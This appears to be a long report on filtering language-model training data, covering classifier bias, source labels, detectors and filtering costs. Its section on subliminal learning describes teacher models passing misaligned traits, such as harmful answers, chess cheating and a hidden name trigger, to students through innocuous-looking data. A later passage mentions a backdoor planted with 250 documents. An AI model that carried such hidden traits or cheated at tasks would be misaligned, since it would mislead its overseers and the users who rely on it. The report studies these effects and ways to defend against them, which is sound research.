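The classifier behind DCLM, a widely used open web dataset, works this way. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses for training AI assistants, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random pages from a cleaned web crawl, which must have included many good ones. The team then scored the whole crawl and kept the top 10%.

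A high score therefore means that a page resembles instructions or answers to questions, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, not that it resembles an encyclopedia or a book. Reddit votes also influence the filter, much as they did when OpenAI used them to choose pages for WebText.

Li and colleagues tried other sources of positive examples while keeping the negative examples and the 10% threshold the same. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows each model's average score on 22 tests, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

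| Source of positive examples | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, a dataset made without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. Its pages went through slightly different processing, but the comparison suggests that using Wikipedia as the standard for good text may be worse than using no quality classifier.

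Labelling each page separately wouldn't necessarily have worked better. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for choosing training text. In a test with smaller models, asking a language model whether each page was helpful also scored lower than the classifier (28.6 against 30.2). For quality, a developer can train models on different selections and keep the labels that work best, whatever they measure. That doesn't work for a property such as hatefulness, because a model's test scores don't measure whether the filter removed the right pages.

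### Whose writing counts as good

A quality classifier can also favour some groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They took positive examples from Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit, and negative examples from Common Crawl. They then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

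Newspapers from larger schools, and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas, had higher average scores. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values, for example, went with a rise of about one percentage point. But the effects add up. By the study's estimates, a school in an urban area where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a rural area where homes cost $100,000 and 20% do. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variance between schools.

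Richer schools may also publish better articles, and the researchers had no independent grades for them. They did have grades for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than those about whether to travel in a group, which tended to describe personal experience.

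The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. This is weaker evidence that its scores don't reflect accuracy, because the reliability ratings covered whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate articles.

### Teaching a classifier to recognise dangerous biology

The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* avoided the crudest form of this problem because its original biology papers all came from one index, PubMed. The threat-related papers were those used to build the filter's keyword list, and another 66,360 covered general biology. Since both sets were scientific papers, the classifier couldn't separate them just by recognising scientific prose.

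However, the classifier then had to judge web pages after learning almost entirely from scientific papers. The team therefore had a small language model rewrite all of the threat-related papers, and some of the general ones, as lectures, exams and articles. They added texts from other fields, such as law and physics, as harmless examples. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged.

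The numbers of training examples suggest that these additions may have created a new proxy:

| Kind of example | Number | Labelled threat-related |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other texts | 74,272 | 21% |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 64,376 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 59,536 | 11% |

A classifier could reduce its training errors by treating the rewriting model's style as a sign of danger and ordinary web style as a sign of safety. Treating ordinary web style as safe would be the more serious problem in a web filter, because the filter would miss dangerous documents. A low threshold offers some protection. The team removed documents that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last training stage, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed less than half as many. The models' test scores showed that the filter as a whole still worked well.

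### News labelled by publisher and by article

Researchers who study political bias often label articles by publisher to save money. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a paper on a Dutch news dataset, explains that this method assumes that partisan publishers print more partisan articles, and so that the labels contain more information than noise.

*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) was a competition to detect hyperpartisan news, which takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing position. It tested publisher labels against labels for individual articles. The data included 754,000 articles from 383 publishers, labelled according to two published lists of partisan outlets, and 1,273 articles each read and rated by three people. No publisher's articles were in both the training and test data, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a publisher it had already seen.

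Different teams won on the two kinds of label. The best team on the individually rated articles classified 82.2% of them correctly, but came eighth on the publisher-labelled test, with 64.3%. The best team on the publisher-labelled test scored 70.6%, but came 27th on the individually rated articles, with 65.6%. Guessing would give 50% on either test.

The two best teams on the individually rated articles trained on just 645 such articles. Five teams that trained only on the 600,000 publisher-labelled articles scored between 57.8% and 72.9%. The teams used different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the winning team also tried adding the publisher-labelled articles to its training data and found no way to benefit from them.

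Kiesel and colleagues suspect that labels based on the publisher are wrong for the most useful examples. A classifier could learn from a neutral report by a partisan publisher that the publisher's style is not what makes an article partisan. If the report is labelled partisan, the classifier learns to treat that style as a sign of partisanship.

Publisher labels also make the test unreliable. If half the articles from hyperpartisan publishers were neutral, a classifier that judged every article correctly would score only 75%.

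The large dataset was still somewhat useful. Three teams trained a classifier on the individually rated articles, ran it on the publisher-labelled ones, and discarded those whose label didn't match its prediction. The teams scored between 74% and 79%.

### Hateful tweets from a few accounts

A classifier trained on individually labelled texts can still learn to recognise a source if most of the bad examples come from the same people. One of the most popular hate speech datasets contains about 16,000 tweets, each labelled as sexist, racist or neither. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset by learning to recognise the writing styles of three people.

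In the same year, Arango, Pérez and Poblete tested how much this mattered in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. They examined two leading methods with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the dataset. Both methods had let information from the test tweets influence training, and correcting this lowered the scores to below 80%. When they tested the methods on tweets from users who weren't in the training data, the scores fell below 44%.

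Part of that last drop may have another cause. When one person has written nearly all the racist tweets, splitting the data by author puts almost all of those tweets in either the training set or the test set. If they are in the test set, the classifier has very few racist tweets to learn from.

The way the tweets were collected also biased a classifier trained on them. The dataset's creators searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the sexist tweets they found were about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

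### A dataset with "0%" unsafe images

Labeling each image with a model avoids relying on source labels, but the result then depends on the model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used the safety classifier LlavaGuard to check 7.94 million synthetic images. It flagged 96,000 (1.2%), and removing these left a dataset with "0%" unsafe images, as judged by LlavaGuard.

An image generator trained on this dataset still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of test prompts, compared with 20.6% for one trained on all the images. Nine-tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe images. With safe prompts, the rate was about 1% for both generators.

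Three other safety classifiers still flagged images in the clean dataset as unsafe. About 78,000 images (1.0%) were flagged by at least two of the three, nearly as many as LlavaGuard had removed, and 14.7% were flagged by at least one.

These images explain only a small part of the unsafe output. When the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers labeled safe and retrained the generator, the rate fell only to 13.6%. The classifiers may all have missed the same unsafe images, but the researchers think the generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. A generator trained on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had labeled safe did worse, producing unsafe images for 23.1% of prompts.

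The measured rate of unsafe outputs also depends on the classifier. For the generator trained on the "0%" dataset, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. A developer who describes a dataset as free of unsafe images should therefore name the classifier that checked it and test the trained model too.

### Finding and reducing source bias

For properties such as hatefulness, the most direct remedy is to label individual items and take both good and bad examples from the same sources. Wiegand and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of posts from each author. A quick check is to list the words most strongly associated with the bad label. In the hate speech dataset, the top three were "commentator", "comedian" and "football", where one would expect insults.

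Developers should also test a classifier on sources it hasn't seen. The classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the hate speech dataset had an F1 score of 80% on other tweets from the same dataset, but between 53% and 62% on five other datasets. Two datasets were closer to random samples, and a classifier trained on either one scored about 85% on the other.

Testing on unseen authors requires knowing who wrote what, and many hate speech datasets leave this out. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of another dataset which tweets shared an author, the organisers refused to say, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. But without some record of authorship, such as an anonymous number for each account, nobody can check whether a classifier has learned to recognise hate speech or just the writing habits of a few people.

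Developers can also examine what a classifier discarded, as Gururangan and colleagues recommend. Varshney and colleagues found good training text among web pages that a combined score from three quality classifiers had ranked just below the top tier. They selected pages from this lower tier by properties such as whether the information would stay useful. Models trained on the selected pages predicted correct answers better than models trained on the whole top tier, by an average of 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. The comparison slightly overstates the lower tier's advantage, because selecting pages with lasting information improved the top tier too.

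## When does the source reveal more than the text?

A hate speech classifier that has only learned to recognise three people's writing has failed, because hatefulness is a property of the words. Other properties are facts about a text's origin, such as who owns it, whether the author agreed to its use, who or what wrote it, and when. The words may contain clues to these facts but aren't enough to establish them.

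Suppose a collection holds two identical copies of a novel, one licensed by the publisher and one from a pirate library. A content filter must treat them alike, because it gives the same output for the same input. If every novel in the collection has seven licensed copies and three pirated ones, no content filter can correctly label more than 70% of the copies as licensed or pirated.

The source can also reveal whether a writer consented to publication. A patient's account of an illness may read the same whether she published it on her blog or somebody leaked it from a private support group.

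A page's text can show the earliest date it could have been written, but not the latest. A page that gives the results of the 2024 Olympics can't be from 2020, but a page that mentions nothing after 2020 could be from any later year, and anyone can type a false date at the top. An archive record can establish the latest date, because if an archive stored the page in 2020, the text existed by then.

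The records of these facts can be wrong, as many licence tags are. Correcting them requires a better record, such as a contract or a crawler's log, rather than a closer reading of the text.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, usually after filtering it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning and first reported it in 2025.

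In the main experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers, without the owl instruction.

This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students didn't show this increase if their teacher had no favourite animal or a different one.

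Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it generate number lists and removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

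The harmful teacher also wrote solutions to school math problems. A filter removed 56% of them, including every wrong answer and anything a language model judged suspicious. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers about 8% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading common outputs themselves, by asking a language model to find them, and by showing the examples to a model in its prompt. None of these methods reliably found any. A developer who only read the data would have no reason to reject it, but might have one after learning which model wrote it.

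### Why the starting model matters

In these experiments, the trait spread reliably only when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The one exception was the pairing of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version assumes that the student learns by least squares to match the teacher's outputs. Both models start with the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For a given training text, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T, and one small training step changes the student's weights by

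Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves opposite to the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, so the result would no longer follow.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside the models. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on that model's numbers acquires nearly the same shift. Applying this shift to a Qwen model made it better at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers, but the corresponding shift in an OLMo model made it worse at predicting them. The same list of numbers can therefore carry a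 signal for one model and not for another.

However, a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students using small Pythia models, which come in versions with different starting weights and training data orders. They counted a student as having learned the preference if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student did.

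| Teacher and student | Students that learned the preference | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect was much weaker between different models, and the strongest cases often followed such long training that the student's general use of language got worse.

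In another experiment, the students trained on text they had written themselves, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

### How robust is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

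Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the amount of data matters too. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. But with 500,000 lists, the fully trainable student also learned the preference strongly. A developer therefore can't show that a dataset is safe by training one test model on it, because the same data may have little effect in one training run and a large effect in another.

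More complex behaviour can spread as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. Another student tried to cheat at chess in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

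### Searching the items for the cause

Finding and removing the items responsible worked only in some cases when Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They estimated how much each number list pushed a student model towards a particular animal. For one Qwen model, removing the lists with the highest scores worked well when the animal was a dog but less well when it was an elephant. For Olmo 3, the scores for whole lists were mostly useless. The method also requires knowing which animal to look for.

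The signal may not be in any single list. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. These random lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They train copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change that all the copies share. This recovered the animal preferences in their tests, but it works only if the developer knows that the datasets came from the same teacher, and that information is source metadata.

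The teacher's name alone doesn't show that a dataset is harmful. Somebody also has to test the teacher, and a test may miss the trait. But if a developer discovers a problem later, a record of which model wrote each dataset lets them find the affected data. Without that record, the developer could have the same trouble as recipients of Amazon's early abuse reports, which lacked URLs.

### Did a person write it?

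Developers may also want to know whether a text came from a model. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study that classified about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A developer who wants human writing can keep only text that an archive stored before that release, or use a detector, a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The date is such strong evidence that researchers use it to test the detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports running two detectors on 1.77 million English pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2019 and 2021, and counting every flag as an error. About 0.3% of the pages (5,278) were flagged by both detectors. Their errors were almost independent, so 0.3% is roughly the product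 of their separate error rates, and at least one detector must have wrongly flagged about 5% of the pages or more.

Commercial detectors do better on some kinds of text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts from before 2022 and all 200 AI texts. These samples are small, so a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) also reports no false alarms for research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But the two detectors missed more than 96% of AI text that software had rewritten to sound human.

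Text that a person wrote and AI edited is harder to classify. In the same tests, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of lightly edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false alarms on essays written before ChatGPT. False alarms were rare when only "AI" labels counted, but GPTZero's became about ten times as common when "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted.

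There is often no way to check a flag on recent text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles by March 2025, compared with 0 to 2.2% each month before AI tools became popular. The detector flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors said they had used AI. It may have missed the others, or their authors may have used AI for only a few sentences.

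Suppose 350 of 1,000 new pages are AI-generated, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses 10% of AI pages. About 5% of the pages left after filtering would be AI-generated. If half of the AI pages had gone through rewriting software and the detector missed 96% of those, the share would be 22%. The date rule would discard all 1,000 pages, including the 650 human ones.

The date rule works well for old text but can't tell human from machine writing in new text. It also depends on using the date when the archive stored that particular copy, not the date on the page. Even a genuine early date isn't perfect proof that a person wrote the text, since spammers and translators used software to produce text long before ChatGPT.

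### Telling the model where a text came from

Developers can also show source metadata to the model during training instead of using it to remove documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs added to the text matched one trained normally on 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topic labels instead made no noticeable difference.

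Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that this was because the labels had been too coarse. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and tested them without metadata on nine benchmarks.

| Placed before each document in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
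| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 groups | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 |

Training with either the full URL or the finer quality score matched normal training with 40% fewer tokens, and training with the free-form description of topic and format did so with 20% fewer. The site name, which most blocklists use, gave about half of the full URL's gain in the final score. The rest of the URL often briefly summarizes the page.

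These results show that a URL contains information a model can use, but they don't show that the text lacks it. The quality scores came from a classifier run on the documents' text, and they saved as many tokens as the URL did. Using both gave no lasting extra benefit, perhaps because they overlap. Even five meaningless tokens, the same for every document, gave a 0.4-point gain, so some of the URL's one-point gain may not come from information about the source.

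Training with metadata can also make a model worse at some tasks. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they did about as well as models trained without metadata.

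## What would it cost to check the content itself?

A developer can use software to check every document for a property that is visible in the text. The price depends mostly on the size of the model that reads the documents. Published costs are usually in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models. In mid-October 2026, an H100, a common NVIDIA chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The dollar conversions that follow use that rate, and would be 29% higher at the median advertised price of $3.53.

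### A price list

The classifiers that use the least compute don't need a GPU. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText, which judges a text by its words and short phrases, can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors (CPUs). The classifier that selected educational pages for FineWeb-Edu is a small neural network, and *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that it needed 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time for the same amount of text.

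More detailed labels take more computing time. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents, each labelled in 12 categories such as subject, page type and technical correctness. The labelling took 512 AMD chips about a week, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours.

The filter for dangerous biology that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, to process about 499 million documents. To search for semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text, which took about two days on eight H100s, or 384 GPU-hours.

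The table converts these figures to a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, which is close to the average length in Essential-Web.

| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One quality score per page | 400 | $1,100 |
| Twelve labels per page | 3,800 | $10,400 |
| Filter for dangerous biology | 5,800 | $15,800 |
| Embeddings for semantic duplicates | 5,900 | $16,200 |

The second row is a rough estimate because it uses the H100 price for AMD chips, and the last row assumes about four bytes of text per token.

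Some content checks take little compute partly because they read only part of each document. The small scorers in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), on German web text, read only the first 1,024 tokens of a page. One tool in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on medical text, reads only the middle 512. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier instead read long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so it could catch a problem on the last page.

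Building a classifier is also cheap once a large model supplies the labels. *Where Does the Signal Live?* reports that training took 4 to 7 GPU-hours for each kind of label, which costs less than $20. To get labeled examples, the FineWeb team had a model with 70 billion parameters score 460,000 pages, and the German team used one of the same size for 500,000. At the speed *Essential-Web v1.0* reports for a similar model, labeling half a million pages would take about 224 GPU-hours, or $610. People would need almost 17,000 hours to label that many pages at two minutes each.

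### The price of a large model

The Essential-Web team measured how many documents one GPU could label per second with different models. At those speeds, a billion documents would cost:

| Model | Documents per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters | 0.54 | $1.4 million |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.40 | $544,000 |
| 0.5 billion, full instructions and long answers | 5.07 | $150,000 |
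| 0.5 billion, no instructions and short answers | 70.28 | $10,800 |

Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with one 64 times smaller made labelling only 3.6 times as fast. Shortening the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times as fast, because generating tokens had taken up most of the small model's running time.

The small model learned its labels from the 32-billion-parameter one and did nearly as well overall. On random pages, its average agreement with two stronger models was 0.71, against 0.74 for its teacher (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But for spotting errors left by text extraction, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27. An average can hide a failure like this, so a developer should test a small model on the property it has to detect.

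Developers can also pay another company to run a large model. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written, if the customer accepts slower batch processing. Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same basis. Leaving out the instructions, a billion documents would cost:

| Model | 51-token answers | 791-token answers |
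|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.94 million | $3.7 million |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $6.3 million | $24.8 million |

Google bills a model's reasoning as output, so asking the model to think before it answers raises the cost, just as asking for a long answer does.

Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input text that a customer sends repeatedly to Claude Fable 5.2, which is 2.5% of the normal input price. Repeating a thousand tokens of instructions for each of a billion documents would therefore add about $200,000 to the cost, instead of $8 million.

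Published estimates can be much higher. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a model trained only on material up to the US fifth-grade level, puts the cost of labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash at about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu had 1.3 trillion tokens at release, so this is about $35 per million tokens of text. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's standard input price is $1.50 per million tokens, so most of the $46 million was probably for instructions and answers.

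*CORTEX* calls using frontier models on trillions of tokens "prohibitively expensive". That is true for a university laboratory but less obvious for a company training a very large model, because a larger model costs more to train on the same data, while the data costs no more to check. O'Brien and colleagues needed 15,632 GPU-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, training it on a trillion tokens would cost about $78,000. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, training a model 100 times as large would cost $7.8 million, and having Gemini 4 Hydrogen read all the data once and give short answers would add about 12%.

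### Under 1% of the compute, but more of the time

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most thorough filter used 0.83% as much computation as training. They counted arithmetic operations on GPUs and left out the keyword search, which ran on CPUs. Processing the training data accounted for only 29% of the filter's total. Just over half came from using a language model to rewrite biology papers as extra training examples for the classifier. A developer has to generate those examples only once, however much data the classifier then processes.

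The filtering run took 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 used for one training run. At the speed the chips reached in training, the arithmetic for reading the data would have taken about 38 GPU-hours, or roughly half an hour on 80 chips. The GPUs were therefore idle or working slowly for most of the day and a half that the run took, perhaps while they waited for the keyword search. A better-organised run could probably use far less GPU time, but a developer who sets aside 0.83% of the training budget for a first attempt may not have enough.

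### Checking in stages

The usual way to save money is to let a cheap check decide which documents deserve an expensive one. With three stages, the total cost is

C = N(c₁ + f₁·c₂ + f₁·f₂·c₃)

where N is the number of documents, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs per document at each stage, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares that the first two stages pass on.

Suppose a developer checks a billion documents with fastText, then checks the flagged ones with Essential-Web's small model, and then checks those still flagged with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, using 791-token answers. The shares flagged by the first two checks can come from the last stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*, where the word list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier left 4.96% flagged. The cost of fastText assumes 5 cents per CPU-hour.

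| Stage | Documents read | Cost per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 1 billion | $0.27 | $270 |
| Small model | 93.6 million | $10.80 | $1,010 |
| Large model | 49.6 million | $3,700 | $184,300 |

The total cost is about $186,000, a twentieth of the cost of sending everything to the large model. The last stage accounts for more than 99% of it, so a wrong guess about the price of a CPU-hour would barely change the total.

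The best way to save more is to send fewer documents to the large model. A second stage that cost ten times as much would recover its extra cost if it passed on just 5% fewer documents. People doing the last stage at two minutes per document would need 1.65 million hours.

### What the first stage misses

A harmful document has to be flagged at every stage before the developer removes it, so the recall of the whole check is the product of the stages' recalls:

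recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here each r is a stage's recall, the share of the harmful documents reaching that stage that it flags. Stages with recalls of 98%, 90% and 90% together catch 79% of the harmful documents. If the first stage catches only 60%, the whole check can catch at most 60%, even with a perfect model at the end.

This is why a first stage should err toward flagging too much. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had 98% recall and only 44 to 58% precision on their test documents, which is a sensible balance for a filter that uses little compute and is followed by a better one.

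The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers took the listed terms from the same collection as the test papers. They also tested the list on web pages, but only on pages it had already flagged, so the test could not reveal dangerous pages that used everyday words and none of the listed terms. The trained models scored poorly on questions about dangerous biology, which suggests that they learned little from such pages, but developers have no comparable test for most properties.

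To find these misses, someone has to read a random sample of the documents the first stage let through. The sample must be large, for the same reason that declaring a website clean takes a lot of reading.

### Clearing one source

If a share p of a site's documents is harmful, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a reader finds nothing harmful in n random documents, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

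Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about one document in 2,000 in Dolma was extremist or hateful. To show that a site has a lower rate, a reader would have to check 6,000 documents (3 × 2,000) and find none that are extremist or hateful. At two minutes each, that would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time reading. If the reader found one, they would have to extend the sample to about 9,500 documents in total without finding another.

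Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents in one Common Crawl collection. Reading enough of each domain to clear it would take up to 3.7 million hours in total. The smaller domains in this group would take somewhat less time, because a sample that covers most of a domain leaves less uncertainty about the rest. The 14.7 million domains with 1,000 or fewer documents would still be unread.

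A site that passes the check can still do a lot of harm. If just under one in 2,000 documents were harmful, a site with a million documents could contain almost 500 harmful ones, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250. The check also doesn't cover pages that the site adds later.

A large model can do most of the reading if the developer enlarges the sample to make up for the pages it misses. In the test by Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4o found 61% of the pages promoting hate or violence. At that rate, the sample has to grow from 6,000 documents to about 9,800, which would cost about $37 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages, a person would have about 98 to check, which would take a little over three hours.

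This reduces the work from 200 hours to an afternoon, but the result is only as reliable as the 61% recall figure. A model's misses may be concentrated on particular sites, such as a forum whose members use coded slang. Recall on that forum could be close to zero, so finding nothing there would be almost no evidence that the forum is clean.

### Costs that aren't on the bill

The strictest filters discard a lot of good text. On two sets of graded reading material, the filter in *LittleLearner* let through almost nothing above fifth-grade level, but it kept only 35 to 42% of the suitable documents. Its developers chose this tradeoff because they wanted a sharp boundary, but a developer short of data couldn't discard that much suitable text.

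*Deep Ignorance* reports small losses from filtering. When only the word list was used throughout training, the model scored 43.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the classifier was also used in the last stage to keep harmless documents the list had flagged, the score was 44.8%, almost the same as without any filter. O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their evidence covers one subject and one model size, and a model built for biologists would probably lose more. Removing single tokens instead of whole documents would keep some of the harmless text, but it would require running a more precise classifier on every flagged passage.

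Staged checks also change what human reviewers see. If one in 2,000 documents on a site is harmful, someone who reads 6,000 at random will see about three harmful ones, compared with about 3,000 if the documents were flagged by a filter with 50% precision. The filter saves many hours of reading, but the remaining hours are much more unpleasant, and violent or sexual material can seriously strain reviewers. A developer can reduce this strain by rotating staff, showing shorter extracts or blurring images, but all of these slow the work down.

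The law prohibits some checks regardless of budget, such as hiring people to sort suspected child abuse images. Privacy law may also restrict sending personal records to another company's model for labelling.

### Five problems compared

The table compares the five main problems, again for a billion documents. It assumes that a toxicity classifier costs the same to run as FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier.

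| Problem | Machine check | Cost | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Small classifier | $1,100 | Defining toxicity and testing the classifier |
| Dangerous knowledge | Word list, then classifier | $15,800 | Supplying expert examples |
| Benchmark leakage | Embeddings, then large model | $16,200, plus $1,900 per benchmark | Deciding what counts as a duplicate |
| Child abuse images | Hash matching | No published price | Lawful checking of matches |
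| Copyright | None that settles ownership | No published price | Tracing who owns each work |

Toxic text is the cheapest to check because a small classifier can judge each document separately. A developer who can afford to train a model can afford this, but getting the labels right is hard.

Finding semantic duplicates costs more because the software has to compare training documents with test questions. The same embeddings work for every benchmark, but each new benchmark needs its own search and judgements. Spiesberger and colleagues took up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets for every question, which gives up to 500,000 pairs for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Judging all 500,000 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cost about $1,900 if a pair is as long as an average document.

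They couldn't afford to embed all of Olmo 3's training data. At their speed, embedding the 3.15 billion web documents in the final mix would take about 18,600 GPU-hours, or $51,000. That is a lot for a small research group but not for a company selling a model. More money wouldn't make the judge more accurate, though. A manual check found that it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other, and 16.5% of such pairs from MBPP.

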